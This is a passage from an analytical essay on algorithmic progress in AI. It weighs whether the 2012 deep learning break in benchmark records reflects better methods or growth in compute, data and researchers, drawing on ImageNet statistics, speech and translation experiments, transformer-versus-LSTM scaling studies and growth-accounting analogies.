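growth rate of A = θ × A^(−h) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ gives the immediate return on effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, the rate rises by only 41%, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent h measures how much harder further percentage gains become as technology improves.

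Besiroglu found that additional researchers brought diminishing returns, but also that past progress helped later research. The second finding may seem to conflict with falling productivity. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A shows how both can be true:

yearly increase in A = θ × A^(1−h) × I^λ

If h is between 0 and 1, a higher level of technology makes the yearly increase larger, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

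The equation also gives the increase in effort that would explain the deep learning break. The log of the winning ImageNet error fell 5.7 times as fast in 2012–2015 as in 2010–2011. If effort were the only cause, it would have had to rise by a factor of 5.7^(1/λ), which is 5.7 if λ is 1 and 32 if λ is 0.5. The required rise would be larger if the problem was getting harder. The average number of teams rose about fourfold between 2010–2011 and 2013–2014, so effort could explain much of the speedup if λ is near 1, but little if λ is much lower.

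### How well can anyone measure the return on effort?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate λ and h in several fields but could conclude little from the data. They began with Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy from 1948 to 2014, in which productivity and the number of researchers both grew steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. Because of this collinearity, the 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. They estimated λ at 1.33 but could not rule out zero (p = 0.13). The data therefore provide only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all, which Bloom and colleagues had to assume to conclude that returns were falling.

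Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has better data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, so Erdil and colleagues could measure effort by the number of tests completed each day. They measured progress by how much less computation the program needed to play equally well. From about 255 observations between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, and could now reject a value of zero (p = 0.004). If that estimate applied to ImageNet, effort would have had to rise more than 80-fold to explain the slope change.

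Stockfish had its own small deep learning break in 2020, when its developers added a lightweight neural network to judge positions and the engine's efficiency jumped. Jumps of that size were uncommon when Erdil and colleagues simulated progress with their fitted model, which accounts for the number of tests. Testing effort therefore seems a poor explanation for the jump, which supports the method view in this case. However, the number of tests doesn't include any work on the network done outside the project.

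When technology and effort both grow exponentially, the ratio λ/h equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of effort, so many analysts estimate it by dividing the two. The same data show that this shortcut can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its number of tests by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4. The full model gives 0.83, about a third as much.

For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation of progress, the estimate that algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions about the exponents and estimated λ/h at 1.44 (90% interval 0.82 to 2.42) and λ alone at 1.41 (interval 0.29 to 6.0). Across the interval for λ, the increase in effort needed to explain the ImageNet slope change runs from 1.3-fold to about 400-fold, so almost any growth in effort would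 be compatible with either view.

Their measure of effort is also a problem for studying 2012, because it counts authors whose papers a database had tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Someone who worked on hand-designed features in 2010 and switched to neural networks in 2013 would be counted as a new researcher. If the series were extended back before 2012, it would rise sharply even if the same people had worked on the problem all along. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones in a new field, because narrow counts start from a lower base.

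Broad counts of research effort are also incomplete. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that counting papers in one field misses contributions from other fields, and counting only a laboratory's own staff and compute misses research done elsewhere.

Research effort includes capital, such as computing hardware, as well as people. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) found that producing ideas in two computer vision tasks depends more on capital than ordinary research does. If so, the labour exponent of 0.8 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from the research industry is probably too high for AI.

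Rapid progress can also draw researchers into a field. The number of ImageNet teams quadrupled the year after AlexNet won, and a regression could easily attribute the progress that attracted the new teams to their work. This would make the estimate of λ too high and favour the input view. If researchers instead work harder when progress stalls, the estimate could be too low. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only through its effect on research effort. Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing one for Stockfish.

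### More attempts at the record

Suppose every attempt is a random draw from the same normal distribution. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 better. More attempts therefore improve the record even if methods stay the same, but each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

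Luck on the test set mattered little on ImageNet. The best of 1,000 equally good systems would have gained only about 0.4 percentage points by chance. The differences between teams were much larger. In 2010, when 11 teams entered, NEC led the next team by 0.175 in log error. The best two of 11 draws are on average 0.52 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation was about 0.33. This estimate is only a rough guide to the scale because it rests on a single gap.

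On this estimate, AlexNet was about 3.2 standard deviations better than the average team of 2010. If methods had not improved since then, about 900 teams would have had to enter for a result that good to be expected. Only 21 had entered by 2012, even counting returning teams each time. The next year's winner was about 4.2 standard deviations better than the 2010 average, which would be very unlikely if methods had not improved and AlexNet had just been lucky.

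The number of teams fell to 4 in 2011 and reached 36 by 2014, and these changes still affect the trend. The table removes their expected effect, using the same spread throughout.

| Period | Yearly fall in log error | Effect of the change in teams | Fall without that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 0.09 | −0.19 | 0.28 |
| 2011–2012 | 0.45 | +0.08 | 0.37 |
| 2012–2014 | 0.45 | +0.14 | 0.31 |

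The slope change falls from 0.36 to 0.03. If the spread were half as large, the change would still shrink to 0.19. The old trend may have looked slow mainly because the 2010 winner was a strong entry from a large field, while the next winner came from a very small field. This result is not independent of the earlier finding that the trend depends on NEC's entry, because the estimate of the spread also comes from NEC's lead. It is still a reason to distrust the old slope.

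The adjustment is probably too large, because it treats all teams as equally promising. If the teams that stayed away in 2011 were mostly weak, their absence barely lowered the winning score. The teams that joined after 2012 may also have been weaker than those already competing, or have copied the same successful network. When attempts have a pairwise correlation of c, the benefit of extra attempts is multiplied by √(1 − c), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Entries from the same team are probably at least that correlated, so the table counts teams rather than entries.

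AlexNet's lead is also hard to explain if the field was improving steadily. Its log error was 0.47 below the runner-up's, more than twice the gap the model predicts between the best two of six teams. Chance could produce a lead that large, but a more natural explanation is that only one team was using a new method well.

### How often should records fall?

The number of attempts also predicts how often records should be broken. If all attempts to date come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The chance of a new record this year is therefore this year's share of all attempts to date. With the same number of attempts every year, that chance falls to one in ten by the tenth year.

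In 1975 the statistician Mark Yang showed that if the number of attempts grows by a constant factor, g, each period, the chance of a new record in each period settles at 1 − 1/g instead of falling towards zero. If attempts double every year, there will be a new record in half of all years indefinitely, even if methods never improve. Frequent records in a fast-growing field are therefore weak evidence of better ideas.

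On ImageNet, the teams that entered in a given year made up 27% of all teams to date in 2011, 29% in 2012, 53% in 2013 and 44% in 2014. In this model, each share is the chance of a record that year, and the years are independent, so the chance of a record in all four is the product, about 2%. Growth in the number of teams alone is therefore unlikely to explain even how regularly the record fell.

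Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from many more records. Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. If they made random attempts at a constant rate, each wait for a new record would be about 2.7 times as long as the previous one, because a better record takes more attempts to beat. In both speedrunning and machine learning, the waits instead stayed roughly constant or grew slowly.

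Exponential growth in attempts could produce constant gaps between records, as in Yang's model. Erdil and Sevilla doubt this explanation because someone who can choose both the growth in attempts and the shape of the distribution can fit any series of records. Actual counts of attempts, like those for ImageNet, limit the choice of growth in attempts.

They also found that, on average, the k-th improvement in a series is proportional to k^(−p), a power law. They estimated p at 0.93 for speedrunning and 0.57 for machine learning. The tenth improvement on a typical machine learning benchmark is therefore about 27% as large as the first, measured in log odds. They could not tell whether a power law or an exponential decline fits the machine learning data better, because most benchmarks have only a few records.

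Individual improvements vary widely around this average. The top of the range that contains 95% of them is about 54 times the bottom. AlexNet was the second improvement on the competition's first winning score. It raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.57, about four times the typical size for a second improvement. The fitted model gives about a 12% chance of a second improvement at least that large, so AlexNet's jump was large but not extraordinary.

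The gains that followed are more unusual. Under the model, improvements should get smaller as the series goes on, but those in 2013, 2014 and 2015 were about 3.5, 6 and 8 times the typical size for their place in it. This looks more like a change in slope than a single jump. The comparison exaggerates the change, however, because each yearly competition recorded all the progress since the previous one as a single improvement, and a growing number of teams contributed to that progress.

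A few of the 25 speedrunning series also switched suddenly from slow to fast progress, though none seems to have done so more than once. Speedrunners have no training compute or datasets to scale up, so records can accelerate without growth in those inputs. Erdil and Sevilla had too few examples to model these breaks, and they did not test whether new techniques or an influx of players caused them.

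## Did older methods catch up when given the same inputs?

Researchers usually stop developing a method once a newer one beats it, so benchmark records cannot show what the older method would have achieved with the newer one's inputs. Experiments can test this by training both methods on the same data or with similar compute. In most of these experiments, deep networks outperformed older methods when both had the same data. But one older family of methods matched some deep networks once researchers trained it on millions of examples, and a newer method could do much worse than an older one when data were scarce.

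### Older methods with the same data or techniques

Speech recognition provides one of the cleanest comparisons because researchers replaced only one part of the system. A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short slices, estimates which sound each slice contains, and combines the estimates with information about which words tend to follow each other. For decades the estimates came from Gaussian mixtures, which describe each sound as a blend of bell curves. By 2012 researchers had replaced the mixtures with deep networks and trained both kinds of system on the same 309 hours of recorded telephone calls, a collection called Switchboard. On one test set, the system got 27.4% of words wrong with Gaussian mixtures and 18.5% with deep networks. On another, the figures were 23.6% and 16.1%.

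An older system trained on 2,000 hours had errors of 18.6% and 17.1% on the same tests. Using the deep network therefore helped at least as much as training an older system on 6.5 times as much data. The true figure is probably higher, because that older system also adapted to each speaker and combined the results of several passes through the recording, and the deep network did neither.

The researchers also varied the shape of the network. One with a single hidden layer and 45 million parameters had an error of 25.7%, compared with 19.6% for one with seven hidden layers and the same number of parameters. This supports the claim by Bengio and colleagues that depth matters as well as size. The deep network also had a preliminary round of training without labels, but this lowered its error on this task by less than one percentage point.

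Compute was not equal, and the researchers gave no figures for it. They could spread the training of Gaussian mixtures over a cluster of ordinary machines, but deep networks were hard to split this way and needed GPUs. The deep network also depended on the method it replaced, because it learned from labels that an older system had assigned to each slice of sound.

Deep networks cut the error by about a third on Switchboard, but by only 7% on 50 hours of broadcast news and 9% on 1,400 hours of YouTube recordings. The older systems for broadcast news and YouTube used features adapted to each speaker. Such refinements tend to help shallow systems more than deep ones, so part of the Switchboard gap may exist because the older system there lacked them.

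Several of the techniques AlexNet's team used on photographs did not depend on deep learning, so older methods could use them too. One was data augmentation, which means training on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, applied augmentation to Fisher vectors, the hand-designed encoding behind the 2011 ImageNet winner and the 2012 runner-up. They compared Fisher vectors with deep networks on a PASCAL dataset of about 10,000 photographs. The scores below are mean average precision, out of 100.

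| Method | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Convolutional network | 77.0 | 79.9 |

Augmentation helped both methods by almost the same amount, so it does not explain the gap between them. Other improvements, such as describing each photograph at more scales, had already raised the Fisher vector score above the 61.7 that the same group measured in an earlier review. Better practice therefore added about six points to the older method's score, but the method was still about 12 points behind.

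This comparison used the same techniques for both methods but not the same data. The convolutional network had first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, while the Fisher vectors came from about 5,000 PASCAL photographs. In the ImageNet competition, AlexNet and the runner-up had the same photographs but used different techniques. AlexNet still led by ten points, so neither extra data nor augmentation seems enough to explain the lead.

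Neither comparison equalised training compute, but Chatfield and colleagues report how long each method took to process a photograph. With augmentation, Fisher vectors took about 120 seconds on one processor core and the network took 2.4 seconds. At 120 seconds per photograph, one core would need about four and a half years to encode ImageNet's training set as Fisher vectors. If it performed a few billion operations a second, the total would be between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ used to train one AlexNet network. The teams of 2010 and 2011 probably ran much lighter versions, so this is not an estimate of their compute. But hand-designed systems could require a lot of compute, and AlexNet's advantage in compute may have been much smaller than the 35-fold speed-up from GPUs.

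Nobody appears to have trained the 2011 winner's method on ImageNet with as much compute as AlexNet used, although that would be the most direct test of whether greater inputs explain the break in records.

### An older method with more compute

Researchers did run such a test on kernel methods, which include support vector machines. These methods classify an example by how similar it is to the training examples. The standard version compares every training example with every other, so ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Researchers had therefore seldom used these methods on datasets as large as those used to train deep networks.

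Lu, May and colleagues (2014), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, avoided the comparisons by using an approximation that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. They projected each example onto a large number of random directions, took the cosine of each result, and gave those numbers to a simple classifier. The inner product of two examples' lists of cosines approximates the similarity between the examples, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples. The resulting models had up to hundreds of millions of parameters. Lu and colleagues compared them with fully connected deep networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below.

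| Task | Best kernel model, test error (%) | Best fully connected network, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 42.2 | 43.3 |
| Bengali speech | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Cantonese speech | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Each method won twice, and the differences are small. On the digits, for example, the network got 16 more images right out of 10,000.

Training time was similar too. On the Bengali recordings, a kernel model with 25,000 random directions needed up to 20 passes through the data at 15 minutes each, on one GPU. A network needed about 10 passes at 28 minutes each, after 12 hours of preliminary training. The best kernel models for speech used 150,000 to 200,000 directions, so they must have needed more compute than the Bengali model. However, kernel models took less compute to develop when trial versions are counted, because they have few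 settings to adjust, while researchers commonly choose the best network from hundreds or thousands of trials.

These results support the input view for speech, where fully connected networks had produced the original break. Kernel methods seem to have fallen behind largely because researchers had rarely trained them at the necessary scale, although the random projections were available before the break. But besides adding compute, Lu and colleagues used a faster training procedure and found a way to train parts of a model in parallel. The speech datasets also had only 20 hours of recordings per language, so the experiment does not show that kernel methods would have kept up on thousands of hours.

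For photographs, Lu and colleagues left out the most important comparison, convolutional networks, because these have knowledge about images built into their design. They acknowledge that such networks do much better on CIFAR-10. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported errors of 11 to 13% on that benchmark with a four-layer convolutional network. Replacing a kernel method with a fully connected deep network thus made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, while adding convolution reduced the error by about 30 percentage points. This fits Brooks's argument about convolution.

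### When the newer method loses

Experiments with a single amount of data can be misleading, because the better method may depend on how much data there is. Koehn and Knowles (2017) showed this in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* by training two English–Spanish translation systems on increasing amounts of the same text. The older, phrase-based system assembled translations from phrases it had seen translated before, and the newer one was a neural network. Koehn and Knowles measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

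| English words in the training text | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

Which system translated better depended on how much data they had. With the least data, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish that had nothing to do with the English. The phrase-based system was still ahead at 5 million words, but the neural system overtook it at about 15 million. Between 24 and 386 million words, each doubling of the data added about 1.4 points to the neural system's score and 0.9 to the phrase-based system's.

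The comparison also depends on what counts as "the same data". A phrase-based system can use text in the target language alone to judge which translation reads most naturally. When Koehn and Knowles gave it two billion extra words of such text, its score rose from 28.4 to 30.4, which closed about three quarters of the gap with the neural system. The result also depends on the test text. In German–English experiments, the two methods did about equally well on the kind of text they had trained on, but the neural system did much worse on unfamiliar kinds. After training on medical documents, for example, it scored 3.9 on legal ones, compared with 10.2 for the phrase-based system.

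The crossing point at 15 million words depended on how the neural systems were tuned. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that earlier comparisons had used settings unsuited to small datasets. With better settings, neural systems beat phrase-based ones on as few as 100,000 words of training data. The result of a same-input experiment therefore depends partly on how each method was tuned, and researchers tend to tune a method for the amount of data they normally use.

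In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested instead how much later techniques could have improved an early deep network. Yann LeCun's group had trained a small convolutional network in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters, and training it on 7,291 images took three days on a workstation. Karpathy rebuilt it and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original images were lost, so he made substitutes from a later collection, and his version had a test error of 4.09%, compared with the original 5.00%. He then added modern techniques one at a time.

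| Change | Passes through the data | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09 |
| Newer measure of error to train against | 23 | 4.38 |
| Newer training procedure (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59 |

The error fell by about 60% without new images or a larger network. This is clear evidence that methods improved within deep learning, but training took almost four times as long and would have needed nearly 12 days in 1989. Karpathy found that running the original network for more passes did not help much, so the extra compute helped only in combination with the new techniques. Dividing the credit for that combined gain between compute and methods would require an arbitrary choice.

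Training on about seven times as many images cut the 1989 network's error by a third, from 4.09% to 2.74%, but the modernised network's by only a fifth, from 1.59% to 1.25%. The modernised network was already training on shifted copies of its images, which partly substitute for new ones, so it makes sense that new images helped it less. However, the test set had only about 2,000 images, so the modernised network's improvement amounts to about seven fewer mistakes, which could be chance.

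A new method can therefore lower the return on an input as well as raise it. In another example, from speech recognition, researchers fed the output of a deep network into a Gaussian mixture system that they had already refined heavily. On broadcast news, this reduced the error by 7% with 50 hours of training data but by only 3% with 430 hours.

Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer, a design that competes with convolutional networks on large image collections. It had about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network but did worse. He concluded that after a few improvements in technique, further progress in 1989 would have needed a bigger computer.

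### A gain that grows with compute

If a new method improves more with added compute than older methods do, its compute-equivalent gain grows as researchers use more compute, so no single number can describe it. The best measurements come from a later change, when transformers replaced LSTMs in language models around 2017. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text in order and updates a running memory after each word, while a transformer compares the words of a passage with one another directly.

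Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. All the models used the same collection of web text, and each design had its own search for the best learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. The researchers measured loss, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and subtracted 1.9 for the part that no model could remove. What remained followed these curves, where C is training compute in FLOP:

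transformer loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's exponent is larger, so it gets more from each doubling of compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer, and dividing that by the transformer's compute gives

compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. Extrapolated to lower compute, the curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice.

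| Where the designs are compared | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Weak target (remaining loss of 3.4) | 7.9 |
| Stronger target (remaining loss of 2.5) | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 |
| Compute typical of 2023 (early transformer) | 352 |

The 2023 figure is for an early transformer, sized by a rule that developers later replaced because it made models too large for their training data. Replacing that rule added another factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues included, such as new response functions and ways of marking word order, had about the same effect at every scale and together added a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from the two changes whose value depends on compute.

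Even that share may be too low. The largest part of the factor of 2.6 comes from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assigned it a constant gain of 2, based on other studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7 in one and 20 in the other for large training runs.

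When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of modern transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design, whose compute grows every year at the historical rate. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct. Because the design never changes, the growth relative to the LSTM comes entirely from the added compute.

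If convolutional networks had a larger scaling exponent than Fisher vectors, their lead would have widened each year as compute grew, even without further improvements to the networks after AlexNet. A single change of method would then have produced a lasting change in the slope of benchmark records instead of a level shift.

Dependence on scale may also help explain why convolutional networks took over computer vision only after 2012, even though LeCun's group had a working one in 1989. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that depends on scale can look unremarkable in small experiments, so researchers may not recognise its value until they have enough compute. Forethought adds that at a large enough scale even a badly built version will beat the older method, which makes the discovery hard to miss.

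### How reliable is the transformer estimate?

The gains of 7.9 and 29 come from curves fitted to small models, but the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the paper's experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less for LSTMs, while an earlier version extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP. The curves might bend between those two scales.

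Small errors in the exponents change the total gain greatly over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930 for the same total, so revisions to the analysis alone have changed it by about a factor of two. Most of the gain came from scale-dependent changes in all these cases, so that conclusion is more certain than any of the totals.

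The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. Better settings might have improved the LSTM's exponent, much as they moved the crossing point in translation. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent. Several found little difference between designs, but one on speech found that transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs.

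*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the improvements may depend so much on scale because developers expected to have more compute and so looked for methods that work well in large training runs. Had compute stayed fixed, they might have found methods that made better use of small runs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet study, adds that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and that few people try to fix this, which makes progress look more dependent on compute and data than it has to be. If so, an experiment that holds compute fixed underestimates what researchers would have achieved had they always worked under that limit.

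### What a common exponent misses

The regression used to adjust a record for inputs assumes that every method has the same scaling exponent. A simple example shows what goes wrong when that is false. Measure compute in multiples of what researchers used in 2012, and suppose that two methods follow these lines:

old method: ln(error) = −0.05 × ln(compute)

new method: ln(error) = −0.10 × ln(compute)

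The methods are equally good at 2012 compute. With ten times that compute, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 10, and with a hundred times it is 100. With a tenth of the compute, the gain is 0.1, so the old method is better. If ln(compute) also rises by 1 every year and everyone switches to the new method in 2012, the log error falls by 0.05 a year before the switch and by 0.10 a year afterwards.

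A regression with one exponent gives an estimate between the two true values. If the periods contain equally many systems with equally varied compute, the estimate is the midpoint, 0.075. A yearly fall of 0.075 is then attributed to compute in both periods, and the time terms account for the difference. As a result, methods appear to get worse by 0.025 a year before 2012 and to improve by 0.025 a year afterwards. The input-adjusted slope change is 0.05, the same as in the raw record, because compute grew at the same rate in both periods.

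None of those yearly changes in methods took place. The only new idea arrived in 2012, and the later gains came from using it with more compute. The regression would also wrongly predict that the error would have kept falling by about 2.5% a year if compute had stopped growing in 2012. Without more compute, the error would not have fallen at all.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges the same weakness in its own estimate of algorithmic progress. Its model assumes that better algorithms add the same amount of capability at every level of compute. Checking this would require comparing leading models at very different amounts of compute, which the paper leaves for future work.

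An interaction term can allow for the difference. Let "new" be 1 for systems that use the new method and 0 for the rest. With data and effort held constant, the regression becomes

ln(error) = a − b × time − s × new − β × ln(compute) − κ × new × ln(compute) + noise

Here β is the old method's exponent, κ (kappa) is the new method's exponent minus the old method's, and s is the new method's advantage at 2012 compute. At any other amount of compute, the advantage, measured in log error, is s + κ × ln(compute). In the example, the regression would give β = 0.05, κ = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, s = 0 and b = 0.

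The variable "new" has to identify a system's method, not just its date. If it meant "after 2012", new × ln(compute) would rise almost in step with the term for a slope change, because compute grew steadily over those years. It would then be hard to distinguish a larger return on compute from a faster flow of ideas. Labelling systems by method helps only if the data include some older methods run with a lot of compute and some newer ones run with little. A record series contains almost none of either, because researchers had abandoned hand-designed features by the time compute was plentiful, and small networks seldom set records. Researchers would need to run new experiments, training Fisher vectors and convolutional networks on the same ImageNet photographs, each with a wide range of compute.

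## Are compute and effort fair controls if deep learning made them grow?

A regression that adjusts for compute and research effort leaves gains from their growth out of the estimated effect of deep learning. That is fair if both would have grown anyway, but not if laboratories bought more compute and researchers joined the field because deep learning worked. The same estimates can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on why compute and effort grew.

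### Three causal stories

In the demand story, deep learning worked first, and its success persuaded people to buy compute and enter the field. Inputs are then mediators, meaning that deep learning improved the record partly by increasing them. Controlling for them leaves only the direct effect, the improvement at unchanged inputs, so the input-adjusted break understates deep learning's total effect. The adjusted break could even be close to zero although the record would never have sped up without the new method.

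In the supply story, cheap GPUs and large datasets arrived first, for reasons unrelated to neural networks, and allowed an old method to outperform its rivals. These inputs are then confounders, outside causes that make the method look better than it was, so controlling for them is correct. If other methods would have gained as much from the same inputs, the adjusted break should be close to zero.

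If deep learning and compute are complements, each raised the value of the other. GPUs did little for image recognition until researchers had a method that could use them, and large networks were not worth designing until someone could train them. Transformers are an example, because their gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many measured gains in algorithms may result from growing compute rather than many separate innovations. Thompson and colleagues add that finding better algorithms may itself take more computing power.

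A small example shows why the regression cannot distinguish between the demand and supply stories. Suppose deep learning lowers the log error by 0.30 at a fixed amount of compute, and compute grows eightfold at about the same time. With a scaling exponent of 0.10, the extra compute lowers the log error by another 0.10 × ln(8) = 0.21, for a total of 0.51. In every row below, the raw break is 0.51 and the input-adjusted break is 0.30, but the total effect of deep learning differs between rows.

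| Why compute grew | Direct effect of deep learning | Effect through compute | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning worked | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Half for each reason | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Chips became cheaper | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The complement story needs different numbers, because the direct effect now depends on the amount of compute. Suppose the log error falls by these amounts from its starting level:

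| | Original compute | Eight times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0 | 0.05 |
| Deep learning | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Deep learning adds 0.05 at the original compute level and 0.46 at the higher one, so an analyst who holds compute fixed can get either estimate, depending on the level chosen. Deep learning alone would have added 0.05, and so would the extra compute alone. The remaining 0.41 of the total 0.51 gain required both, so no adjustment can attribute it to one or the other.

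The transformer is an example of this problem. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from published results that older designs would need 7.2 times as much compute to match it (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). They add that this estimate may be too low if the transformer also made it worthwhile to use more compute, because their method credits the resulting gains to compute.

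### Which came first?

Dates give some evidence about whether deep learning made compute grow, but they don't settle the question. The compute trend bends somewhere between 2010 and 2012, which suggests that compute was already growing faster when AlexNet won. But deep learning's earlier, smaller successes in speech and digit recognition could have attracted some of that compute. The source of the hardware is better evidence.

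Manufacturers built GPUs to draw graphics. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) explains that until 2007, programmers could use GPUs for anything else only by rewriting their calculations as graphics operations. Researchers ran small neural networks this way in 2005, with modest gains in speed. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs. These developments all came before AlexNet, so they cannot have been a response to it.

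By 2009 graphics cards offered much larger gains in speed. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared a desktop graphics card with an ordinary processor on deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled examples one layer at a time. The card was 12 to 72 times faster, and the largest networks gained the most. For a network with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the processor took more than a day. The earlier networks they list had only 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters.

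The same paper is the source of the 5- to 15-fold speed-up that Thompson and colleagues give for the first deep networks on GPUs. That figure actually belongs to sparse coding, a different way of learning features. For large fully connected networks, researchers had most of the GPU's advantage three years before AlexNet. (The speed-up was only about tenfold for networks whose units each looked at one patch of the image, which are closer to AlexNet's design.)

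Cireşan and colleagues provide the best early case for the supply story. They asked whether plain, fully connected networks had failed on handwritten digits because the method was poor or because nobody had trained them for long enough. They used standard back-propagation, the decades-old procedure for adjusting a network's connections, and continually deformed the training images so that the network rarely trained on the same one twice. A graphics card ran the training steps 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

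In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues trained a network that got 0.35% of the MNIST test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method and 0.70% for a plain network with one hidden layer from 2003. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card and would have taken about six months without the card's 40-fold speed-up. They concluded that hardware progress may matter more than advances in algorithms.

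But the new record meant only four fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits, which could be chance. More importantly, a convolutional network had already reached an error rate of 0.40% in 2003, two years before those first experiments with GPUs. So even with a great deal of extra compute, the plain network only roughly matched what a better design had achieved seven years earlier.

GPUs alone also explain the timing poorly. A desktop card could train networks with tens of millions of parameters in 2009, but the ImageNet record did not break until 2012. ImageNet's labelled photographs became available in between, and AlexNet's team made design changes. Fei-Fei Li's team had collected the photographs without neural networks in mind, so they fit the supply explanation, but the design changes were part of the method itself.

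After 2012 the evidence favours the demand story, in which deep learning's success drove the growth in compute and research effort. Total compute depends on the speed of each chip, the number of chips and how long they run, and the last two more plausibly reflect spending decisions. Training AlexNet took about 11 chip-days. ResNeXt-101 used eight GPUs for more than ten days in 2017, or over 80 chip-days, and NoisyStudent took about 6,000 chip-days in 2019. Laboratories are unlikely to have spent so much on a method that had not worked. Chip speed was no longer independent of deep learning either, since Google designed the TPUs used for NoisyStudent to run neural networks. Research effort also grew after deep learning succeeded, with four times as many ImageNet teams in the year after AlexNet's win.

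Compute, data and research effort are therefore fairer controls for the 2012 jump in benchmark records than for the change in slope. The inputs behind the jump were largely in place beforehand, so adjusting for them is reasonable. Much of the later growth in inputs was a response to the jump, so adjusting the slope change for all of it removes part of deep learning's own effect.

### The same dispute in growth accounting

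Economists face a similar question in growth accounting, which divides economic growth among capital, labour and a remainder called the Solow residual, which they usually interpret as technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likens algorithmic progress to this residual. Better technology makes investment more profitable, so companies buy more machines. Economists have argued for decades over whether capital or technology should get the credit for what those machines produce.

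A standard equation for the economy is

output = capital^α × (technology × labour)^(1−α)

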